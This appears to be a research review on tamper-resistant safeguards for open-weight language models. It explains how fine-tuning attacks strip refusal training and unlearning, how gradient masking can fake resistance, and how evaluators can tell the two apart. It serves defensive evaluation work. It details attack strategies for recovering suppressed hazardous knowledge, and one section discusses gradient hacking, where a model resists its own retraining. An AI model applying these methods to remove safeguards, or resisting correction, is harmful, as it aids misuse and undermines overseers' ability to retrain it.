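# Gradient Masking and Genuine Fine-Tuning Resistance in Tamper-Resistant Language Models

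## What fine-tuning attacks do to open models, and how resistance is measured

A tamper-resistant language model has been trained so that later training should not bring back something its developers suppressed, such as specialist knowledge about dangerous pathogens or a readiness to answer harmful requests. The idea comes from the debate over open-weight models. A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, its weights, which hold what the model learned from text. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that researchers in this field often use, has about eight billion of them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model, filter its answers and close accounts. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in private and change any of the numbers, and nobody can recall the copies. Monitoring, moderation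 and access controls no longer apply at that stage, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

A tampering attack is any change to a released model's weights meant to remove a safeguard. Attackers usually do this by fine-tuning, or training the finished model a little further on a small, chosen set of texts. A tamper-resistant safeguard should survive such attacks up to a stated budget. The best-known method for building one, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. It is unclear whether TAR and similar methods make the suppressed material hard to restore, or only give the attacker's training procedure useless signals while nearby weights that would restore the material still exist. Researchers call the latter gradient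 masking.

### Why ordinary safeguards come off

Developers protect models mostly through refusal training. They fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and often reward refusals in a further round of training on human ratings. This works fairly well against people who can only prompt the model, but badly against anyone who can fine-tune it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024), which introduced TAR, reports the effect of fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model. Before any attack, the model gave harmful answers to 14.7% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals). After fine-tuning, the rate rose to 72.5%, averaged over five slightly different versions of the attack. Each version made ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant goes along with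 harmful instructions, or about 170 steps at 32 conversations per step. Mazeika (2024), one of the paper's authors, said in a talk of the same title that a couple of steps had been enough to strip Llama-2's safeguards, and that he thought this had happened within a week of the model's release.

This is probably because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely alters them. If so, a short fine-tuning run to undo refusal training only has to remove the wrapper.

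Unlearning tries to suppress the knowledge itself after training. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer as the model reads. RMU pushes these vectors towards random noise on texts from a "forget set" and tries to leave the model as it was on a "retain set" of other material. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 70.5% on a multiple-choice test of biology with possible weapons uses, where guessing gives 25%. After RMU, Tamirisa and colleagues measured 31.2%. They then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, which raised the average score to 64.9%, restoring about 34 of the 39 lost points. Some of those attacks trained on biology texts, but the model probably did not learn the facts afresh from them, because it recovered within 500 steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, models whose training data never contained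 the material stayed weak on it through 10,000 steps of training on such texts.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude from earlier attacks that safeguards of this kind consistently fail within several hundred steps or fewer. In the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models, five with special defences, and searched over 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Under its worst attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 while keeping at least nine-tenths of its score on a general test. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, so a developer adapting a model to an ordinary task can remove a safeguard by accident.

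### One step of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning repeats a single operation, usually hundreds or thousands of times:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

θₜ is all the weights after t steps, and Bₜ is the handful of texts the attacker uses at that step. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is only informative close to the current weights, and most of the choices below concern how far to rely on it.

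The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. A rate that is too small barely changes the weights in 500 steps, while one that is too large makes them overshoot and raises the loss, sometimes until the model produces gibberish. Most of the attacks in the TAR paper use 0.00002 or 0.00004.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so a gradient a hundred times larger produces a step a hundred times longer. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. AdamW, a close variant, is the usual choice for language models.

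Warmup raises the learning rate gradually over the first steps (30 in some of the TAR paper's tests), so that a very large gradient at the start does little harm. The schedule determines the learning rate afterwards, which may stay constant, fall along a cosine curve, or fall and restart.

A batch is the set of texts used to compute one gradient. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but takes more compute. Step counts are therefore hard to compare across batch sizes, since 500 steps with batches of 128 process four times as much text as 500 steps with batches of 32. The random seed determines the random parts of a run, mainly the order of the texts, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different results.

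LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the most common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The TAR paper's tests use adapters of rank 16, which means training about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million for a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows.

### The attacker's budget

In Tamirisa and colleagues' threat model, the defender releases a model with a built-in safeguard. The attacker, who has all the weights, then changes them to push a safety score as low as possible within reasonable compute limits, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. The threat model excludes attackers who use a significant fraction of the model's pretraining compute, since they could train an unprotected model instead. It also excludes jailbreak prompts. The paper tests only fine-tuning attacks, although an attacker can also delete neurons or edit weights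 directly.

An attack can run for far more than 500 steps and still use much less computation than pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their longest attack ran for 10,000 steps over 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining, and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. A safeguard that holds for 500 steps has therefore been tested only near the low end of the computation its own threat model allows an attacker.

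A limited claim of resistance can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies only that the safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. But the burglar chooses which of those tools to use, just as someone attacking a model chooses the optimizer, learning rate and seed, and can try several. Averaging the results can hide a successful attack. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model's accuracy at the guessing level of 25% and one attack raises it to 70%. The average is under 27%, which looks like near-perfect resistance, even though the attacker has a working model. The headline figures in the TAR paper are averages of this kind, with the separate attacks shown alongside. Hossain and colleagues report the worst case next to the average.

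*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports resistance as the number of steps needed to reach a fixed score that counts as recovery. A step count gives a better idea of how much training an attack needs than a pass or fail at step 500, but it applies only to the optimizer and settings used.

### What the scores leave out

The biology test above is WMDP-Bio, one part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to hazardous work, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge itself. The benchmark does not test laboratory skill or the ability to plan a long project.

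A model can also raise its score on the benchmark without learning any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model that scores 45% may not have recovered any biology knowledge. They therefore made a harder subset of 868 questions by removing every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the others.

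The wording around a question also affects measured accuracy. The standard procedure checks only which of the letters A to D the model ranks highest. Qi and colleagues put the same questions to the first public TAR biology model in Llama-3's chat format, then had GPT-4o and human readers identify the answers in its free-text replies. Accuracy rose from about 25% to above 45% without any change to the weights. They interpret this as retained knowledge, which is probably right, though always choosing the longest answer could reach a similar figure. TAR's developers traced the weakness to biology texts accidentally included in their retain set, and their second version does not show it.

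Most of this work measures general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 school, university and professional subjects. A model can do passably on it and still be unable to write. In the re-tests by Qi and colleagues, the second TAR model lost about 11 points on MMLU, from 65.7% to 55.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that call for a worked answer, it fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, because much of its output was nonsense. It also garbled its replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". To check for damage to harmless biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues report high-school and college biology separately from the 53 MMLU subjects that have little to do with biology, since a safeguard should spare both. A drop in a multiple-choice score can still warn of wider damage. When an attack in *TamperBench* lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder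 relative of MMLU, by a tenth or more, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least as much in 79 to 89% of cases. That finding doesn't cover models whose MMLU-Pro score holds up.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It measures a model's willingness to answer, not its knowledge. The first TAR biology model scored lower on the standard biology test than the model it came from, but it complied with 58.3% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 22.2% for the original. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Hossain and colleagues use a grader called StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness, though a convincing answer may still be wrong. When they chose attack settings for harmfulness alone,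 the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, fell from 59% to 18%, so the model was probably much less dangerous despite appearing more so. They therefore count only attacks that reduce a model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness before the attack, so its 0.90 afterwards reflects a weak safeguard at least as much as a strong attack.

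### Safety and ability together

A defender could beat every fine-tuning attack of 500 steps by overwriting the weights with random noise. Tamirisa and colleagues make this point, and require a safeguard to do well on general ability as well as on safety. Two of the defences that Hossain and colleagues rebuilt, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the scores of Llama models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, from 38–46% to 7–9%, about what guessing would give. Even so, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or more.

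Evaluators need to measure general ability both before and after the attack. The first measurement shows how much the safeguard degrades the model for ordinary users, and the second shows whether the attacker ends up with a useful model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that where TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, general ability was also low. They consider this acceptable, since preserving the model is the attacker's problem. That is a fair position for a user who only wants the model to stay useless to criminals.

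A low score after an attack is ambiguous. The fine-tuning may have failed because restoring the knowledge takes a lot of training. Or its first few steps may have changed the weights so much that the model could no longer answer anything, in which case a gentler run might succeed. Both outcomes show up as 25% on WMDP-Bio, so a tester has to change the settings and run the attack again to tell them apart.

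### Networks that might resist their own training

Whether the resistance is genuine also matters outside the study of misuse, because some alignment researchers ask whether a capable AI system could protect its own goals from further training, a hypothetical behaviour they call gradient hacking. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, says such methods seem hard to pull off but are very important to know about if they are feasible. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes testing for the ability directly by instructing a model to resist fine-tuning. Weights that resist gradient descent would at least show that such protection is possible. In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope (2021) trained a toy network to withstand retraining, using a method similar to TAR's, and offered it as evidence that weights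 can interfere with training. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, uses TAR to argue the opposite. TAR's developers control the optimizer and the data and can set the weights directly, yet their safeguards still fail within several hundred steps, so a model with less control would probably do worse. The post allows that better methods may come. Its argument would be much weaker if some TAR-like model resisted every optimizer, while Pope's would be much weaker if the resistance came from a blocked gradient that a different attack could get around.

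## The obfuscated-gradients lesson and what it means for attacks on weights

Researchers first ran into blocked gradients in image classifiers, networks that assign a probability to each possible label for a picture. Changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier pick the wrong label, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Attackers usually find one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like fine-tuning but changes the pixels instead of the weights. At each step the attacker computes how the loss on the correct label would respond to each pixel, nudges the pixels to raise the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond a set limit. For small colour pictures the usual limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 8 levels out of 256.

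By 2018 many new defences appeared to withstand PGD. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the pixel limits each paper had set. The original tests had missed adversarial examples that existed within those limits.

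Gradient masking is an older and broader term than "obfuscated gradients", which Athalye and colleagues reserve for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, for example because they add a step that has no gradient. They contrast these defences with networks that learn during training to produce misleading gradients. If TAR masks gradients, the masking is learned, because TAR changes only the Llama model's weights, not its architecture. The three kinds of obfuscated gradient still help explain how an optimizer can fail when a solution is nearby.

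### How the seven defences failed

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Moving the pixel from 0.61 to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, and at 0.7 the row gains another one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no useful direction. Under an attack that the defence's developers designed for these rows, the network still classified 50% of pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged but, when computing the gradient, replaced the step function with a smooth function of the same overall shape. Accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on pixel changes. They call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

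Another defence made gradients stochastic by enlarging each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels across, then randomly padding it with blank pixels to reach 331. A gradient computed for one random draw is therefore a poor guide to the next. The developers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of draws and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many draws as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method they call Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

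Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. The gradient of a chain of operations is a product with one factor per operation. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000, so the attacker's step is either negligible or far too large. PixelDefend, a third defence, used a generative model to rebuild each picture into a more probable one before classifying it, which made the chain extremely long. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy under attack and considered an attack through the whole chain impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the rebuilding step, and accuracy fell to 9%.

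Athalye and colleagues partially broke a similar defence called Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the closest one that a generator network can produce. They searched through the generator's inputs, so that every candidate was already a picture the generator could make, and found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version was imperfect and altered those pictures anyway. A BPDA attack on the real version still left 55% accuracy.

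The defenses in two of the nine papers held up. Both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked pictures correctly. The better one kept 47% accuracy at the 0.031 limit. TAR's developers say adversarial training inspired their method, so the success of these two defenses is mildly encouraging for TAR.

The developers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result with the developers' attack, but accuracy fell to 30% under BPDA, well below that of adversarial training alone. They attributed this to training against an attack too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. Since TAR also trains against simulated attackers, it may resist only attackers who resemble them.

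### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients. Most of them violate the principle that an attacker with more freedom should do at least as well as one with less. An attack of many steps can do whatever a one-step attack can, so it should succeed at least as often. An attacker who sees the whole network (white-box) should beat one who sees only its answers (black-box). With no limit on pixel changes, an attacker can turn the picture into anything, so the attack should always succeed. Raising the limit should raise the success rate. Finally, if trying 100,000 random points near a picture finds an adversarial example where a gradient attack found none, the gradient attack was searching badly.

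The original results for thermometer encoding included one of these signs. Adversarial images made against a different network, without gradients from the defended one, cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

The signs are reasons for suspicion, but their absence does little to show that a defence is free of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began treating the absence of the signs as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested the list on Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. Its original developers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training on an ordinary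 network and several versions with the noise, using pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. At a limit of 4/255, ten-step PGD left the ordinary network with 50.9% accuracy and the standard noisy version with 60.6%, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy version fell to 44.5%, below the ordinary network. The same reversal appeared in all 16 comparisons, which covered two architectures and two pixel limits.

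Popovic and colleagues relied on the original developers' report for the five signs and did not repeat those tests, so a more careful search might have found one. That would not help a reader who has only a developer's word that none were found. An attack designed for the noise exposed it, together with a control that used the same network and adversarial training but not the defence.

### The signs carried over to weights

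Athalye and colleagues studied changes to images. The second and third columns below are inferences from their list, not a validated test. The third column gives an ordinary explanation that an evaluator needs to rule out before concluding that the gradients are the cause.

| Sign in attacks on images | Likely counterpart in attacks on weights | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One step succeeds more often than many | A run of a few steps recovers more of the suppressed task than a longer run with the same settings | The longer run damaged the whole model |
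| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | Recovery without gradients, for example through prompts or pruning, where fine-tuning fails | The fine-tuning used unsuitable texts |
| Attacks fail even with no limit on the change | Thousands of steps on the suppressed subject leave the score at chance, while a model that never learned the subject improves | The learning rate was far too low or too high |
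| Random search finds what gradients miss | A new random seed, or a small change of learning rate, turns failure into full recovery | Undefended models are just as erratic under this attack |
| A larger limit does not raise success | More steps, more texts or more trainable weights leave recovery flat | The texts have nothing more to teach |

Recovery without gradients is probably the most informative sign, because it shows that the knowledge is still in the weights. If a prompt can draw an answer out of a model, a small weight change very likely exists that would make the model give the answer without the prompt. A fine-tuning run that doesn't find such a change has missed a nearby solution. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that simple attacks already get past defences against fine-tuning.

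A jump in success after a small change of learning rate is weaker evidence of gradient masking. Every model, defended or not, trains badly above some learning rate, so a small change near that threshold can turn failure into success. The evidence is stronger if the attack on the defended model succeeds only within a narrow range of learning rates that a standard recipe misses. An attacker can find that range by trying a few values, so the defence adds little beyond those extra runs.

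The last row of the table has a published counterpart in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), which starts from advice that Carlini and co-authors gave in 2019 to people testing image defences. They recommended plotting the attack's success against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps doesn't increase it. For fine-tuning, the number of steps corresponds to how long the attacker trains. Image testers look for a flat curve, which means they have run the attack long enough, whereas evaluators of attacks on weights want to know where the curve starts to rise, since it nearly always does.

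### Where the analogy breaks

Attacks on image classifiers limit how much the attacker can change the image, because a classifier that answers "dog" has made no mistake if the attacker has turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Weight changes have no such limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this holds for attacks on language models generally, because a harmful answer is harmful however far the attacker went to get it. Limiting the distance in weight space would protect nobody, because an attacker has no reason to care how far the weights have moved.

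An attacker with no limit on training can break any model, in the extreme case by overwriting all the weights and training a new one. Weights that defeat a defence therefore always exist, so their existence can't show that the defence masks gradients. It is more useful to ask how much training the most efficient attack needs.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues rejected artificial limits on an attacker's computation, such as allowing fewer than several thousand attack steps. They wrote that a defence does not increase robustness by making an adversarial example take ten seconds to generate instead of one. By that standard, testing a safeguard against only 500 steps of fine-tuning provides very little evidence that it is robust.

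But the standard suits attacks on images better than attacks on weights. Attacking one image takes so little compute that a tenfold increase makes little practical difference. Even the 50,000 steps that Athalye and colleagues spent on each image against Defense-GAN took under a minute. Fine-tuning takes more compute, and its natural ceiling is the compute needed to train an unprotected model from scratch. Ten times the 17 hours of O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack is about a week, which would discourage few determined attackers. A thousand times is almost two years on the same hardware, which would exclude many people. A large enough compute requirement therefore does protect a model, provided that it applies to the best attack and not just to the one the developer tried.

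An attack on weights also has to succeed only once. Attackers of image classifiers start again with each image, and researchers report the share of images that the classifier still gets right. Someone who recovers a language model's suppressed knowledge can share the resulting weights, so that others need no further training, or publish settings that work, so that others need only the final training run. This is another reason to judge a safeguard by the best attack on it, as Athalye and colleagues already recommend for each image.

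Testing is harder too. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change both the model and the prompt is strictly more powerful than one who alters images. The tester has to establish that gradients are smooth and useful across the weights, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as an image. There are also many more settings to get wrong. Athalye and colleagues reported that the choice of optimizer mattered far less than using an attack with many steps, but testers can't assume this for weights, because an exploding gradient that ruins a run with SGD may have little effect on one with Adam.

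The attacker's goal is also less clear-cut. Rando and colleagues write that attackers need not preserve a language model's general ability, as long as they extract the harmful information. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model stays capable. The second position seems closer to the truth for any task that takes reasoning or several steps, though a model with poor general scores might still recite a dangerous fact it had memorised.

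Fine-tuning can also add knowledge to a model, whereas altering an input image cannot add any to a classifier. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) examines, for each attack on an unlearned model, whether the recovered information was still in the weights or was introduced by the attack. Any model trained on biology textbooks for long enough will learn biology, even if it had no biology knowledge before. A high score after such training does not show whether the knowledge was masked unless the evaluator knows how quickly a model without that knowledge would have reached the same score.

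### Masking, genuine resistance and the cases between

Because resistance is a cost, the definitions have to compare costs. Let c(a, θ) be the amount of training or other computation that an attack a needs to bring a model with weights θ up to a set score on the suppressed task, with its general ability mostly intact. An attack here includes the choice of method, optimizer, settings and texts. The resistance of the model is the cost of the cheapest attack:

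R(θ) = minₐ c(a, θ)

The baseline is the same quantity for a control model, R(θ₀). The control should be the same model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, but without the tamper-resistance training. Otherwise the measured improvement would include whatever the ordinary safeguard already achieved.

Gradient masking means that the standard attack takes a lot of work or fails, while R(θ) is close to R(θ₀). The optimizer gets useless gradients, but another optimizer, another setting or a gradient-free method succeeds with about as much work as the control requires. Genuine resistance means that R(θ) stays above a stated budget, whichever optimizer or settings the attacker uses, and that R(θ₀) is well below that budget. A defense can also fall between these two cases, when the best attack on the defended model needs more work than the best attack on the control,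 but not enough more to stop someone who could have carried out the attack on the control.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the control recovers in 100 steps and the developer's attack on the defended model still fails after 5,000. If a different learning rate recovers the defended model in 110 steps, the defence was masking. If the best attack anyone can find takes 300 steps, the defence has tripled the number of steps needed, which is a real but nearly worthless gain. If every attack takes more than 50,000 steps, the resistance is genuine up to 50,000 steps and unknown after that. A defence can fit two of these cases at once. The 300-step defence was also masking, since the developer's attack still failed after 5,000 steps, more than 16 times as many as the best attack needed.

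No one can compute the minimum over all attacks. Each successful attack sets an upper limit on R(θ), and failed attacks don't change that limit. Once the standard attack has failed, a single successful attack that needs few resources can establish masking, but no number of failed attacks can establish genuine resistance. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which a defender has to show that no successful attack exists while a critic needs to find only one.

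There is some dispute about whether the compute spent searching for a working attack should count toward a model's resistance. Qi and colleagues say durable safeguards promise to raise the adversary's costs, and an attacker who tries 40 settings to find one that works has to do 40 runs. But only the first attacker has to do this search. It seems best to report the compute used by the successful run and by the search separately, and to base claims of genuine resistance on the successful run.

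Zloczower and colleagues provide an example of the middle case. They applied six defences, not including TAR, to four open models, then fine-tuned the defended models and undefended copies on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. This alone is weak evidence against the defences, because the smallest rise was 0.022 and a defence could allow some rise while still slowing an attacker considerably. The comparison with the undefended copies is stronger evidence against them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. In most defended runs, harmfulness also rose within the first pass through the data, over the same stretch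 of training as in the undefended model, so the delay was small.

One pairing did much better, with a defence called VAA keeping Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended model's general-ability score was 0.425 before the attack, against 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and 0.378 at the end of the harshest run, so some of that safety may just be damage to the model. Zloczower and colleagues used a single random seed, one dataset and one kind of attack, which is enough to show that a defence fails but not to establish whether VAA makes Zephyr genuinely resistant or only masks a weakness that a different optimizer would expose.

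### Tests that tell them apart

An evaluator can check the gradient directly. For a small learning rate η, basic calculus predicts how far one step of plain gradient descent should lower the loss on the texts that produced the gradient g:

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖²

Here ‖g‖² is the sum of the gradient's squared entries. If the loss doesn't fall as predicted even for a tiny η, something is numerically wrong and the gradient is shattered in the 2018 sense. If the loss falls for a tiny η but rises sharply at an ordinary one, the gradient is correct and the loss surface is sharply curved. The attacker then needs smaller steps or a better-suited optimizer, and how much extra training this takes depends on the curvature.

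A third outcome is that the loss falls as predicted but the score on the suppressed task doesn't improve. The gradient is then accurate, but following it doesn't help with the task, perhaps because the model only learns to imitate the style of the texts. Athalye and colleagues found a similar problem in one of the nine papers they examined, which proposed detecting adversarial pictures by their distance to their nearest neighbours among clean ones. The measure had a gradient, but it depended on a picture's current neighbours, which changed as the picture was altered. They evaded the detector by ignoring it and making pictures that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

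The most important test is still to vary the attack. If changing the optimizer, learning rate, warmup, batch size or seed leads to recovery with about as much effort as on the control, the original attack failed because of masking. The evaluator should also tune the attack on the control, because an untuned attack there makes any defence look better. The search should include at least one adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of how the defence works, since Popovic and colleagues found their reversal only by using one. If the easiest successful attack still takes several times more effort than on the control after these tests, the added effort is probably real, and the evaluator can report its size.

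Measuring a model throughout an attack helps to distinguish a delay from a barrier. Older tests measured only the start and the end, but the testing framework *TamperTest* tracks safety and general ability throughout and condenses the results into a single figure called the tamper resistance integral. A curve that stays flat and then climbs as steeply as the control's suggests that the attacker only had to get past an obstacle near the released weights. A similar pattern appeared on a small scale in an early version of TAR's training, which taught the model to make the simulated attacker's loss explode for the first few steps while it stayed low later on. A curve that climbs slowly all the way is more consistent with relearning. Neither shape is conclusive, because each curve, like any single figure computed from it, describes one attack at one set of settings.

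Attacks without gradients test whether the model still has the knowledge. If prompts or direct edits to the weights bring it back, the defence has not removed it, and fine-tuning must have failed for some other reason. If they do not, the knowledge may be gone or only well hidden.

For that reason, the evaluator also needs to run the same attack, with the same texts, on a model that never learned the material. If the defended model recovers much faster than this one, some of the knowledge survived the safeguard. If the two learn at the same pace, the attack is probably teaching the subject from scratch, which is about the best result a safeguard on knowledge can achieve. If the defended model learns far more slowly, the most likely cause is a general obstacle to training, because having once known a fact can't make it harder to relearn. The evaluator can test this by fine-tuning both models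 on a harmless new subject. If the defended model fails to learn that too, the safeguard is blocking the optimizer regardless of the subject, and an attack that gets around the obstacle may recover the old knowledge.

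## How TAR is trained and what its developers found

TAR grew out of an earlier attempt to make a model a bad starting point for one kind of fine-tuning. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) tried to make a released model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would rather train one from scratch, while keeping it useful for other purposes. They called this task blocking, and described making the adversary need more data or making the training converge more slowly. Their method, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), largely prevented a small BERT-style model (a language model that reads text in both directions) from learning to identify people's gender, without harming its ability to classify their professions. Simpler adversarial losses without meta-learning did not hinder the adversary much.

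MLAC and TAR use meta-learning to find weights from which fine-tuning on one subject works badly. Meta-learning usually has the opposite aim, finding weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning will work well on many new tasks. Both methods use two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on the forbidden subject. In the outer loop, the developer updates the original weights so that the next simulated attack will work less well. Tamirisa and colleagues applied this approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The settings below come from their 2024 preprint, and the version published at ICLR in 2025 describes the same algorithm.

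### Random Mapping, the initial safeguard

Before simulating any attacks, the developers make the model bad at the suppressed subject with an unlearning method of their own, Random Mapping. Like RMU, it works on activations. Each token gets a fixed random vector, and training turns the model's activations for that token, in every layer, until they line up with the vector. The loss is

1 − |cos(h_θ(x), r(x))|

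averaged over texts x on the suppressed subject. Here h_θ(x) stands for the activations of a model with weights θ, and r(x) for the random vectors. The cosine is 0 when two vectors are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line, so the loss reaches zero once every activation lies along its random vector. A second term, the usual next-word loss on harmless texts, protects the rest of the model.

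For the biology model, the texts to forget were 54,258 passages from a biology dataset by the Camel AI project and 7,558 passages that another language model had labelled as cellular biology, taken from the Pile, a large public text collection. The texts to retain were 42,426 other passages from the same part of the Pile, mixed with conversations in which an assistant follows instructions.

Random Mapping alone is about as easy to remove as other unlearning. It lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 27.3%, close to guessing, but the average score rose back to 59.4% after the preprint's 28 fine-tuning attacks. When the developers ran only the later stage of simulated attacks, the model scored 47.3% before the fine-tuning attacks and 46.9% after them. The simulated attacks therefore seem to provide nearly all the resistance, while Random Mapping provides a lower starting score. In line with this, Tamirisa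 and colleagues changed their description of the initial safeguard from important for strong tamper-resistance in the preprint to crucial for the score before an attack in the published version.

### One outer step

The second stage repeats the following round 750 times:

1. Starting from the current weights, the developers fine-tune the model for 64 steps on the suppressed subject, as an attacker would.
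2. At intervals along that run, for example every four steps, they measure how far the attack has got, using a separate batch of texts on the same subject, and compute the gradient of that measure.
3. They average these gradients, then return to the weights they had before the attack.
4. They compute another gradient, on harmless texts, that protects the model's general ability.
5. They change the original weights using a weighted sum of the two gradients.

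In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated attacker ends up with after starting from θ. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack has failed, and D_TR is the set of held-out texts on which the developers measure it. E is an average over attacks drawn from a training set of attackers. L_retain is the retain loss and D_retain the harmless texts. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and general ability, and in the biology model they were 4.0 for resistance and 1.0 for retention.

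The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_G₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the next-word loss on a harmless text x. The other part is the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those of G₀, the model as it stood after Random Mapping. This part penalises changes in how the model processes harmless text, even when its predictions are still right. Without it, accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology fell from 54.9% to 49.6%, and the average biology score after attack rose from 31.3% to 38.7%.

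The first term averages over the simulated attacks, which matters for the question of masking. Henderson and colleagues defined the adversary as someone who searches a set of adaptation procedures, including their settings, for the one that works best. Under that definition, a defender would train against the most effective attack in the set. Because TAR trains against the average attack, weights that thoroughly defeat most of the simulated attackers can still reach a low loss even if they resist one of them poorly.

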